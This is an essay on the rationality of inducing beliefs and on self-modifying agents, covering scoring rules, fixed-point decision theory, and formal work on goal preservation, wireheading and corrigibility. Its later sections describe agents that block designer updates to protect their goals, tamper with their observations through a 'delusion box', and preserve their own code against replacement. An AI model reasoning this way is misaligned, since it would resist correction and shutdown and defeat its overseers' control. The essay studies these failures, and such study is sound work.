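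That choice also has strange results. The handstand student knows that if she becomes certain of success, she will be perfectly accurate. Yet if her credence is now 0.5, the standard formula gives becoming certain an expected score of −0.5, which is worse than the −0.25 for staying at 0.5. The formula can also favour being unsure of one's own beliefs. If she is 50% confident that she will have a particular credence tomorrow, the formula gives an expected score of −0.25 to being 50% confident tomorrow that she has it, and −0.5 to being certain either way. But being certain and right about her own credence would improve her accuracy with no loss elsewhere. Carr infers that the formula measures how close a list of numbers is to the truth, and that its defenders still have to explain why a person should care about that more than about the accuracy of the beliefs she will actually have.

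## Inducing a belief for its practical benefits

At the edge of his chasm, Bob would be just as accurate if he were certain of falling as if he were certain of landing. But he would rather land, so he has a practical reason to become confident that he will. Acting on that reason is difficult, because people don't seem able to believe things just by deciding to.

### Whether anyone can believe at will

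The philosopher William Alston asked readers to imagine being offered $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. He thought nobody could do it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) reports that many later writers agree. Sharon Ryan replies that a decent driver couldn't run over a mother and child for a million dollars either, yet she is free when she drives past them. An agent may therefore control whether she does something and still be unable to do it for money. Ryan's reply may defend the freedom of belief, but it doesn't show that anyone can adopt a belief for a reward.

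Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the concept of belief rules out believing at will. Human biology merely happens to prevent people from blushing at will, but he thought that no possible creature could believe at will. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, finds two arguments in the passage. The first is that believing something means taking it to be true, so an agent who knew she could acquire a state whether or not its content was true could not, before acquiring it, seriously think of it as a belief. The second is that, afterwards, she would have to regard the claim as true while knowing that she had adopted it regardless of its truth. Since she can't do both, she could never recognise that she had succeeded, and so could never know that she had the ability.

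Critics have found gaps in both arguments. Barbara Winters points out that someone might be able to believe at will without knowing it. Jonathan Bennett imagines a people who occasionally will themselves to believe something when the evidence is inconclusive, and immediately forget how they came to believe it. Others think that ordinary people can choose whether to believe something when the evidence is balanced. In Blake Roeber's example, someone walking towards a blurred road sign reaches a point where her evidence supports believing that it says "Exit 15" exactly as well as it supports suspending judgement.

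Winters defends the narrower claim that nobody can hold a belief while thinking that it arose, and persists, in a way that has nothing to do with its truth. This is more plausible than Williams's claim, and it implies that anyone planning to induce a belief in themselves will have to forget what they did, find independent support for the belief, or make it true.

Nearly everyone accepts that people can change their beliefs indirectly. Richard Feldman gives the example of a man who wants to believe that his office lights are off, so he turns them off. Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God was a good bet. He advised readers who accepted the argument but still couldn't believe to live as believers do, attending mass and taking holy water, until belief followed. Hypnosis is another route, and philosophers also discuss a hypothetical pill that changes beliefs. Turning off the lights changes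 the facts, so the evidence supports the new belief. Pascal's method works slowly, if at all, so a model of it should treat belief as a possible result of attending mass.

### The toxin puzzle

Intentions, like beliefs, are hard to form just to get a reward. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

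She would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She can foresee this at midnight, so she expects not to drink, and someone who expects to change her mind does not yet have the intention. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, it is widely, though not universally, agreed that ordinary rational agents couldn't form the intention just by deciding to. An agent capable of resolute choice might manage it, because she would go on to drink the toxin in the afternoon.

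Kavka concludes that reasons for acting limit what people can intend, as evidence limits what they can believe. The contract in the story rules out several tricks that would otherwise work. For example, she could have hired a hitman to kill her if she didn't drink, which would have given her a reason to drink, much as turning off the lights gives Feldman's man real evidence that they are off. Or she could have hired a hypnotist to implant the intention without giving her a reason, which is closer to taking a belief pill. Either way, she would probably have drunk the toxin, so she would have gotten the million dollars but been ill for a day.

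### Reasons to believe and reasons to bring a belief about

Philosophers disagree about whether the benefits of a belief, such as the million dollars or the better recovery a patient might get from confidence, count as reasons for the belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pamela Hieronymi argues that believing something means settling the question of whether it is true. The patient's better prospects bear on whether confidence would be useful. They are therefore a reason to bring the belief about, for instance by choosing cheerful company, but not a reason for the belief itself.

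Susanna Rinard rejects this division. In *Equal Treatment for Belief*, she proposes answering "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?" In *No Exception for Belief*, Rinard (2017) argues that if wearing a raincoat is rational just when it maximises expected value, then believing something is also rational just when it maximises expected value. Her view avoids the conclusion that the patient should make herself confident but shouldn't be confident.

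Rinard's view is appealing because it makes no exception for belief. The toxin puzzle weakens this advantage, because intending to drink would maximise expected value, yet many people doubt that a rational agent could intend it. If they are right, belief is not the only state that a rational agent can't adopt just for a reward, and Hieronymi's account may be as uniform as Rinard's.

The dispute makes little difference to whether the patient should spend an evening with cheerful friends, since both sides count the better recovery as a reason to go. They disagree about whether she is rational once the evening has made her confident. If she thinks that only evidence can justify a belief, though, she will tend to lose her confidence whenever she reviews her reasons for it, so she should expect the benefit to be shorter-lived.

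### Scoring the act that induces the belief

An agent can judge whether to induce a belief in four steps:

1. Describe the act that would produce the belief, including its price and its chance of working.
2. Using present credences, estimate how having the belief would change the facts, and score that change.
3. List the later choices that the belief will govern, and predict what the agent will choose in each while holding it.
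4. Score those choices by present credences too, and compare them with what the agent would otherwise have chosen.

Suppose a performer has a 40% chance of winning a prize of 100, and confidence would raise her chance to 60%. A free method, such as a pep talk, would reliably make her 95% confident that she will win. Using it would raise her expected prize from 40 to 60.

Before she goes on, someone offers her a side bet that gains 10 if she wins the prize and loses 50 if she doesn't. Without the pep talk, she would decline. With it, she thinks the bet is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so she accepts. But her real chance of winning is 60%, so the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14. This reduces the value of the pep talk to 20 − 14 = 6, so it is still worth having. If the bet would lose 100 instead of 50, she would still accept it, but the pep talk would be a mistake because its value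 would be 20 − 34 = −14.

| Side bet | Value at her induced credence of 95% | Value at her real chance of 60% | Net gain from the pep talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 20 |
| Gains 10 or loses 50 | 7 | −14 | 6 |
| Gains 10 or loses 100 | 4.5 | −34 | −14 |
| Gains 10 or loses 200 | −0.5 | −74, but she declines | 20 |

The last bet does no harm because it is so bad that even an overconfident performer will turn it down. Bets with a loss between 65 and 190 are harmful because she will accept them, and they take away more than the pep talk gained.

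If she had evaluated the pep talk using the credence it would give her, it would have seemed to gain her 62 with the first bet and 59.5 with the second.

She may not know whether anyone will offer her a bet. If the chance that someone offers her the bet that can lose 100 is *r*, the pep talk is worth 20 − 34*r*, so she should have it as long as *r* is below about 59%. If her confidence lasts long enough for two people to offer her the bet that can lose 50, she will accept both and end up 8 worse off than if she had stayed unsure.

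She may be able to keep the benefit and avoid the harm. She could ask her manager beforehand to refuse all bets on her behalf, which would restore the full 20. She could also look for a weaker pep talk that raises her credence to only 80%. She would then decline both harmful bets, since she accepts them only if her credence is above 83% and 91% respectively, and she would keep the full benefit if the lower credence improved her performance just as much.

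### Pricing a false belief when the later choices are unknown

Few people can list every decision a belief will guide. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) shows how an agent can assign a value to a credence without knowing which decisions she will face, as long as she has some idea of which kinds are likely.

Levinstein describes each decision by two numbers. One is its *cutoff*, the credence above which the agent should act as if the claim were true. The other is its *stakes*, the sum of what she would lose by wrongly acting and by wrongly holding back. The performer's first side bet has stakes of 50 + 10 = 60 and a cutoff of 50/60, or about 0.83. A mistaken credence does no harm unless the cutoff lies between that credence and the real chance. For an overconfident agent, the expected harm from such a decision is then:

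harm = stakes × (cutoff − real chance)

For the first bet this is 60 × (5/6 − 0.6) = 14, and for the second it is 110 × (10/11 − 0.6) = 34, the same figures as before.

An agent who doesn't know which decisions she will face averages the harm over all the cutoffs they might have. Suppose the performer expects one decision with stakes of 100, and its cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected harm from her overconfidence is then 100 × (0.95 − 0.6)² ÷ 2, or about 6, so a pep talk that gains 20 is worth having.

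The square in this calculation is the one in the quadratic accuracy score. Levinstein uses a 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which shows that averaging over possible decisions in this way always produces a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if the agent gives some weight to nearly every cutoff. Equal weight for all cutoffs gives the quadratic score. Extra weight near 0 and 1 gives the logarithmic score, which suits someone buying fire insurance, because a credence of 0.01 in a fire justifies a much larger premium than a credence of 0.0001. Levinstein can therefore explain why an agent with purely practical aims would use a proper rule, which defenders of accuracy for its own sake find hard to do.

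However, Levinstein assumes for simplicity that an agent's credences neither affect the events they are about nor have any value in themselves. His method gives the harm from the performer's false belief but leaves out the 20 she gains from it, which she has to calculate separately.

### Fixed-point decision theory

Some beneficial beliefs are true once the agent holds them. Rik Peels imagines a scientist with a perfect mind-reading device who promises to give someone $10 if that person comes to believe they will receive it. In an example from Andrew Reisner, a machine reads Alice's prediction of the number it will display. If her prediction *n* is zero or more, it shows n/2 + 1, and otherwise it shows n/2 − 1. Only predictions of 2 and −2 will be correct. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, argues that in self-fulfilling cases people ought to believe whatever would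 be best if true. On this view, if the machine paid Alice the number on its display in pounds, she should believe that it will show 2.

Abram Demski turns this idea into a general theory in *FixDT*, a post that credits many of its ideas to Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others. The agent doesn't start with a set of credences. She starts with a map, *b*, which takes any credences *p* that she might adopt and returns the credences that would be correct if she adopted them. If she thinks that her beliefs have no influence on the world, *b* returns the same answer whatever she puts in, and that answer is her ordinary prior. She then chooses *p* under two constraints:

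epistemic constraint: b(p) = p

instrumental constraint: of all the *p* that satisfy the epistemic constraint, choose the one with the highest expected utility

The first constraint limits her to fixed points, and under the second she picks the best one. Every credence satisfies the first constraint for Bob, but he wants to survive, so under the second he should choose to be certain that he will land.

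Suppose the performer's chance of winning is 40% if her credence is at most 0.45, 60% if it is at least 0.55, and rises steadily in between. The fixed points are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and she should adopt 0.6. She then gains the full 20 and declines both harmful bets, because her credence is correct. The pep talk that left her 95% confident would violate the epistemic constraint, since b(0.95) is only 0.6.

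This constraint can also rule out a beneficial pep talk. If confidence helped only at credences above 0.9, and raised her chance no higher than 60%, her only fixed point would be 0.4. She would have to forgo the pep talk even if nobody was going to offer her a bet. Under the four-step procedure, she should get the pep talk, so the two methods differ on whether an agent may ever benefit from a false belief.

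Some maps have no fixed point, such as one where Alice gets her promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. Demski therefore requires *b* to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. Alice's map would then have to fall steeply around 1/2 without jumping, and her credence could settle close to 1/2. He defends the requirement on the grounds that an agent can know her own mind only with limited precision.

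Demski then proposes treating actions as self-fulfilling beliefs. An engineer could wire a robot's motor to switch on whenever the robot's credence that the motor will be on exceeds 3/4. The robot will then be right whether it is certain that the motor will be on or certain that it will be off, and it chooses between these beliefs as it would between any other fixed points. The robot needs no built-in list of actions, because an action is just something in the world that responds to its credences. On this view, when a person types, her fingers respond to what she expects them to type.

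### Learning which beliefs are self-fulfilling

The robot still has to find out what it controls. If engineers must tell it which motors respond to its credences, doing without a list of actions achieves little. Demski considers an agent who has several hypotheses about the true map and uses their weighted average as *b*. After each observation, she gives more weight to the hypotheses that were pulling her credence towards what happened. For example, suppose her credence in rain was 1/2 and one hypothesis implied a credence of 1/3. If it stayed dry, that hypothesis should gain weight.

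Suppose the performer gives equal weight to the true map and to a pessimistic one, which returns the point halfway between any credence and 0.4. At a credence of 0.6, the true map returns 0.6 and the pessimistic one returns 0.5. The average is 0.55, so 0.6 is no longer a fixed point for her. She adopts her only remaining fixed point, 0.4, and wins 40% of the time. Because both maps predict that rate, further performances won't change their weights, and she will never discover that confidence would have helped.

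Demski compares this to a known flaw in *futarchy*, a proposal to make decisions by betting on their results. Someone who dislikes an option can bet heavily that it will turn out badly. If the bets dissuade everyone from choosing it, the market refunds them, so a false prediction can block an option without any risk to the bettor. Demski thinks a scheme by Caspar Oesterheld may be the best remedy for the betting problem, but has no specific proposal for combining the two.

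How well an agent can learn a fixed point depends on what happens near it. Under the true map, if the performer's credence is 0.57, she wins 60% of the time. Hypotheses that pull her credence up towards 0.6 predict better than those that pull it down, so they gain weight. This makes 0.6 an *attracting* fixed point. If her credence is 0.52, she wins 54% of the time, which is further from 0.5 than her credence, so hypotheses that pull her back towards 0.5 lose weight. If she keeps replacing her credence with the resulting chance, it goes from 0.52 to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.60. The fixed point at 0.5 is therefore *repelling*.

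Demski concludes that agents can probably learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones, though he offers a sketch, not a proof. This would be a serious limitation, because the attracting points may be terrible and the repelling ones excellent. Agents may also fail to reach an attracting point. The performer's best fixed point is attracting, but she never gets close enough to be drawn in while the pessimistic map has half the weight.

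### Biasing beliefs towards success

Active inference suggests a remedy, since its agents also act by predicting their own actions and favor predictions they would like to come true. Demski considers two ways to use this idea.

One option is to build the bias into the robot's motor. The motor would read the robot's credences, shift them towards better outcomes and act on the result, so that only the best actions were fixed points. But the motor would then need to compute which outcomes are better. If it can do that, it might as well choose the action directly, which brings back ordinary decision theory.

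The other approach is to bias the credences. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the runs keep increasing. The executives tell them to report 10% less than they believe. This might calm depositors for a while, but the forecasts would no longer be the reporters' actual probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

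*Agents as webs of beliefs*, a post from June 2026, gives a numerical example of the same difficulty. A runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. Her credence that she will train is 25%, so her credence that she will win is 12%. To pursue her goal as in active inference, she fixes her credence in winning at 28% and adjusts her other credences to fit. Her credence that she will train rises to 75%, and because this belief is self-fulfilling, she becomes more likely to train. But she ought to train for certain, and the 75% results only from her choice of 28%. If she had chosen a number above 36%, she would have had to distort her beliefs about how much training helps.

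The post proposes replacing the fixed credence with a gentle upward pull. Evidence constrains the runner's beliefs about the effects of training but not her belief about whether she will train, so even a slight pull could move that belief nearly to certainty. This solves her problem. It helps the performer less, because a credence slightly above 0.4 still leaves her with a 40% chance, and her credence soon drifts back. The post acknowledges that such agents might get stuck this way, unable to jump to a better equilibrium.

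### Replies to the pessimism

One commenter on *FixDT* sees little wrong with relying on attracting fixed points, and describes an agent that learns which of two switches it controls. The other switch behaves like a fair coin. The switch the agent controls exaggerates its credences, so that a credence of 0.6 in "up" puts the switch up 79% of the time. At first the agent thinks it equally likely to control either switch, and it can settle on a credence of about 0.68 in "up" for both. The switch it controls will then be up about 85% of the time and the other 50% of the time, so the agent soon learns from the record which is which. If the switch dampened the agent's credences instead, the only fixed point would be 1/2 and the agent would have nothing to choose.

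This is useful in robotics because an engineer can design motors that exaggerate, whereas nobody designs how depositors respond to a forecast of bank runs.

Another commenter argued that every learner has this problem. If doing a handstand in some very specific way would bring about utopia, nobody will ever find out, and nobody blames decision theory for that. The commenter also suggested finding repelling points by exploring around them. If the world pushes the agent's credence down when it is slightly below some value and up when it is slightly above, a continuous map must have a fixed point in between. Demski replied that an agent who obeys the epistemic constraint can visit only points she already believes are fixed, so she can't explore freely enough to confirm a new one. The commenter answered that she can still learn from the points she visits, and that new points become available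 as her beliefs change.

That answer doesn't help the performer, since the only credence she can reach is 0.4, where her two maps make the same prediction. She could escape by temporarily breaking the constraint. Suppose she finds a pep talk that raises her credence to 0.6. The true map then predicts that she will win 60% of the time and the pessimistic one predicts 50%, so her results are evidence about which map is right. If she updates the weights by conditionalization, it will take about 20 such performances, on average, for the pessimistic map's weight to fall from 0.5 to below 0.4. A credence just above 0.55 then becomes a fixed point, and she can keep learning without the pep talks.

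## Judging a change to one's own goals or policy

The performer's pep talk changed one of her beliefs but not her goals. An agent that changes its goals or policy has to predict what its successor will do and decide whether to score the results by its present goals or the successor's. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice and compares three ways of making it.

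### Actions that choose a successor

In their model, every action combines an ordinary action in the world, such as a chess move, with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent's initial policy chooses only its first action. That action sets the second policy, which chooses the second action, and so on. An agent that wants to stay the same chooses its current policy again at each step. A new utility function changes behaviour indirectly, because the agent's future self will do whatever is best by that function.

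A policy in this model maps the agent's whole history to an action, so ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. A chess program that changes its openings after a run of losses may still be following the same policy, one that already specified how to respond to losses. A robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code does modify itself. So does a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, even if it didn't foresee the damage.

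The main example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and has a utility of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that permanently replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose it has ten games left and expects to win six. If it types the command, every game will have a utility of 1 whatever happens, so the agent will stop trying and lose all ten.

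Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they value an action:

hedonistic value = utility by the new function + γ × value of continuing with the present policy

ignorant value = utility by the current function + γ × value of continuing with the present policy

realistic value = utility by the current function + γ × value of continuing with the new policy

Each value is an average over the observations the agent might make next, and *γ* discounts later utility, as in a POMDP. With no discounting, the three agents reach different verdicts on the command:

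| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of sending the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Sends it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Declines |

The ignorant agent thinks it will keep trying to win after the command, so it sees no difference between sending the command and not sending it, and may send it by accident. If it decided by coin toss before each game, it would win 0.6 games on average instead of 6. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its environment typically build ignorant agents. But an agent can have an accurate model of its own code and still be ignorant in this sense if it doesn't use that model when it values its actions.

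### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues judge each agent by the utility it can really expect under its original function, and prove one theorem about each.

Switching to the constant function at every opportunity is optimal for the hedonistic agent. This gives it the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), after any history. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that value is 10, however badly the agent plays. The result still holds if the agent foresees that its behaviour will change.

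The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in a self-modification, so even an optimal ignorant agent may make itself useless at any step.

The third theorem shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. To see why, suppose the agent's current policy is optimal and one possible successor would choose a suboptimal action after some observation. Another available successor would act optimally after that observation and do as well as the first after all the others. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so the first successor has a strictly lower expected value, and an optimal policy won't select it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to each policy after it.

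The theorem allows harmless changes, such as switching to code that plays the same moves faster. A designer who penalised all self-modification would lose this benefit. The theorem covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor might still play terribly after an opening that the agent never plays.

The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, which is the first assumption Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing. It also assumes that the agent is already a perfect planner, so no modification can improve its play. Ordinary agents can improve by modifying themselves, but they can also misjudge what a modification will do. For example, a patch might have an 80% chance of raising the chess agent's expected wins from 6 to 8 and a 20% chance of breaking the program, leaving it with no wins. Under the realistic rule, installing the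 patch gives 6.4 expected wins, so the agent should install it. If the chance of success were below 75%, it should not, so proofs and tests of a modification can be very valuable.

### Why agents might protect their goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued informally that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The robot reasons as a realistic agent would. A hedonistic agent might welcome the change if checkers were easier to win, so Omohundro's claim depends on how the agent values its future.

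*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proves a version of the argument. The agent chooses its action and next policy together, picking the pair with the highest value under its current utility function. A strictly better policy would have to do strictly better after some later observation, but the agent's current policy already picks the best pair there, so no policy can beat it. The proof assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain, and that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program.

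The first of these assumptions makes the result weaker than the 2016 theorem. Hibbard shows that never modifying oneself is an optimal policy, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true for the ignorant agent. They show that a realistic agent can choose any option tied for best without harming itself.

A realistic agent will sometimes change its goals on purpose. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* mentions defeated military systems that would prefer a partial change of goals to destruction, and very poor systems that might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products. Suppose the chess agent's owners will shut it down unless it agrees to care mainly about checkers. It would still win two games of chess if it agreed and none if it were shut down, so it should agree.

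An agent may also gain from a change that others can see. Suppose a rival threatens to cancel the remaining games unless the agent deliberately loses three of the six it would have won. An agent that cares only about winning will give in, since three wins are better than none. If it first rewrites its utility function so that losing on purpose is the worst possible outcome, and the rival can read its code, the rival gains nothing by making the threat and the agent wins all six. The 2016 theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent's observations never depend on how it has modified itself. The realistic rule still gives the right answer if the agent includes the rival's reaction in its forecast.

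### The delusion box

A realistic agent can also tamper with the inputs to its utility function while leaving the function itself intact. If the chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, it could rig the program that reports the results. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this as a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses that alters the agent's observations however the agent specifies. They consider four agents with different goals.

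The first agent maximizes reward, which is part of its observations, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be its credence that the box exists and *r* its average reward if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Its expected reward per step is at least *P* if it uses the box and at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) if it doesn't, since a world without a box might give the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 71% if *r* is 0.6. The threshold is lower if the agent expects less than the full reward in a world without a box. If it expected 0.6 whether or not the box existed, it would use the box once *P* exceeded 60%.

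The second agent wants to reach a goal, which it recognises from its observations, and its utility halves with each step of delay. If real success takes five steps and faking the observations takes two, the box is worth using once *P* exceeds 1/8. The third agent wants to predict its observations correctly, so it has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. It gets more utility from observations it had thought less probable, so it looks for whatever it can't yet predict. Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box consistently, because the box would hide the parts of the world it still has to learn about. They call their reasoning "arguments" instead of proofs. This one concerns an idealised agent that can already forecast exactly how the world will respond, though they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. A designer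 still can't make a chess-playing agent safe by making it seek knowledge, because it would then study whatever surprised it most and might never finish a game.

Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already gets maximum reward, so the only remaining danger is that something will replace its program. In a simplified case where the only possible replacement gets no reward, the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. Everitt and colleagues worry that a hedonistic agent could also try to preserve itself after rewriting its utility function, which would make it hard to stop, though they add that it might just as well not care about being shut down.

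Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In one of his examples, the agent can see a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the switch's position. If it watches the switch, it knows the answer on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. If it uses the box to feed itself false observations, it has to guess every time, for an average of 0.5. The agent leaves the box off because losing the information would lower its average utility by 0.375 per step.

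This protection lasts only as long as the information is useful. Hibbard notes that in a world with no randomness, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no value on further observation. The agent's designer also has to describe what the agent should care about before it has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model or several things. Hibbard supports the remedy with two small examples and doesn't prove that it works for any broad class of agents.

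### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Under the realistic rule, an agent scores the future by its current goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require this, though it seems obvious that it should. They separate means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). They argue that dropping a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

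In the comments on Southan's post about *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer has the goal, so she leaves the wall half finished. According to the paper, she was never means-irrational.

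The critic replies that she was irrational when she left the button alone, because she still had the goal then and keeping it was a necessary means to a blue wall. Southan and colleagues answer that an agent may rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails. The critic objects that neglecting a necessary means makes a choice means-irrational, whether or not the agent later fails at a goal it still has.

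The critic's position is stronger if Marian's goal is that the wall end up blue, because that goal can go unmet after she stops caring about it. If she wants only to act each day on the goals she has that day, she has no reason to press the button. In the comments, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AI systems might keep their goals for reasons other than means-rationality. The dispute affects how widely the 2016 theorem applies, but not the theorem itself. If Southan and colleagues are right, we can't infer that an agent will judge the future by its present goals just because it is rational. We would need to know how it was built or trained.

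### When the present goal is mistaken

An agent that protects its goals will do so even when they are bad. Suppose the chess agent's designers send an update that would replace its goal of winning with the goal of teaching beginners. Under its current goal, accepting the update is worth 0 and blocking it is worth 6, so a realistic agent blocks it. Everitt and colleagues list *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction, as an unsolved problem.

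*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal method for constructing goals that lead an agent to accept updates. The agent in its model starts out realistic, since it foresees that it will pursue the new goal once its goal changes. The method has the agent choose its actions as if updates through a designated channel would leave its goal unchanged. The chess agent would then expect six wins whether or not it blocked the channel, so it would leave the channel open if blocking took any effort. The agent is in effect ignorant about updates through that channel, but it remains realistic about all other changes and so still has a reason to resist a stranger who tries to rewrite its goal some other way.

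Everitt and colleagues raise a similar problem about agents that learn their values over time. Suppose an agent values job Y at 5 and job X at 6, and a period of reflection is equally likely to change its value for X to 10 or to 2. In the first case it would still take X. In the second it would take Y, a loss of 1 by its present values. It therefore expects reflection to lower its present utility by 0.5, so it will avoid reflecting if it can.

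The result changes if the agent treats the 6 as an estimate. Suppose it thinks X is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to it, and that reflection would reveal which. If it chooses now, it takes X and expects 6. If it reflects first, it expects (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, so reflection is worth 1.5. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a theorem of this kind, extending Good's result from uncertainty about the world to uncertainty about one's own values. The paper concludes that rational choice has two stages, refining one's values and then maximising. It also finds that refinement still brings expected gains in some strategic settings where Good's guarantee fails.

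A designer who wants an agent to keep learning its values should therefore give it a fixed aim that it is unsure how to achieve, rather than a series of different aims. Everitt and colleagues describe a third problem that this doesn't help with. Agents often have to try actions that seem worse to find out whether their beliefs about the world are right, and a realistic agent that expects those trials to lower its utility may remove the part of its program that makes it try them.

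Another approach is to let goals change but control how fast. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) gives an agent goals about how its goals should develop. One kind of metagoal guides the system towards goals that stay roughly the same as it modifies itself further, and another lets the goals keep evolving at a moderate pace. For the first kind, the paper uses the contraction mapping theorem. If each revision brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeated revisions converge on a single fixed point. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.8 to speed, and each revision moves the weight halfway towards 0.4. The weight goes to 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and so on, approaching 0.4, and it would also approach 0.4 if it started at 0.

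The theorem guarantees that the goals will settle, but whether the final goals are good depends entirely on the revision rule. The agent must also want to follow that rule. An agent that gives speed a weight of 0.8 would refuse the first revision if it judged the revision only by its present goals.

### Agents that edit their own beliefs

The 2016 model lets the agent change its policy or its utility function but not edit its beliefs, which change only in response to what it does and observes. An agent that could edit its beliefs would face the same choice of viewpoint when judging the edit. A hedonistic agent would evaluate the edit using the credences it would have afterwards, and a realistic agent would use its current credences, as the performer should when she evaluates a pep talk.

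However, the proof that realistic agents are safe does not carry over. If confidence improves a performance, what the agent observes depends on its own modification, and the theorem assumes that it doesn't. If the agent's current credences are wrong, it will also judge a correct edit to be a mistake. Suppose the chess agent is 90% confident that an opening loses, and someone offers a patch that would make it 90% confident that the opening wins. The agent declines because it currently believes the patch would lead it to play a losing opening. It would accept only if it took the offer itself as evidence about the opening, for instance because the patch came from a stronger player.

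Hibbard notes that an agent can't recognise a better model of the world by looking ahead, because it has to forecast with the model it already has. Instead, it has to compare the models' predictions with its record of what happened. In his framework this is ordinary learning, so his proof that the agent won't modify itself doesn't rule out improvements to its beliefs.

An agent can judge a past change to its goals or policy by looking back only if its record is reliable. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) drop the assumption that an agent's memory is safe from its environment. They show that in certain environments an agent can then be optimal only if it behaves randomly.

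The agent also needs to keep its ability to learn intact. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that can edit five parts of itself: the hypotheses it can represent, its rule for updating them, its memory, its utility function, and its procedure for choosing which edits to accept. The paper draws on earlier work showing that edits that improve performance can also destroy the conditions for learning. Certain general guarantees of learning continue to hold only if there is a fixed limit on how complex the agent's hypotheses can become.

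To see why, suppose the chess agent keeps adding hypotheses until it can exactly fit any record of 20 games followed by any result in the 21st. The record gives it no reason to expect a win over a loss. Each addition may have looked like an improvement because it explained the past games better. A realistic agent would avoid this if it could foresee the damage, but the 2016 model doesn't represent the damage.

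### Choices that change a person's values

People can rarely change their goals directly, but they often make choices that they expect to change what they value. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes a person's values. Pettigrew's examples are becoming a parent and emigrating. Someone's current values may favour staying childless, even though she would be glad to be a parent if she became one.

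Asking whether she would approve afterwards doesn't settle the matter. Pettigrew discusses this test for nudges, which are subtle ways of steering people's choices. Paul and Cass Sunstein had objected that if a nudge leads to a transformative experience, the person may approve of it only because it changed her values. The hedonistic chess agent would also pass this test, since after the command it would be delighted with its ten losses.

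In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. On his view, she should choose using her current credences and a weighted average of all these selves' utilities. He rejects three simpler answers: that her utilities don't really change, that she should appeal to higher-order utilities, and that there is one true utility function for her to use.

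Suppose she now values staying childless at 6 and being a parent at 4. If she has a child, she will value being a parent at 9, and if she doesn't, her values will stay the same. Leaving her past selves aside, let *w* be the weight she gives to her future self:

value of having a child = (1 − w) × 4 + w × 9 = 4 + 5w

value of staying childless = 6

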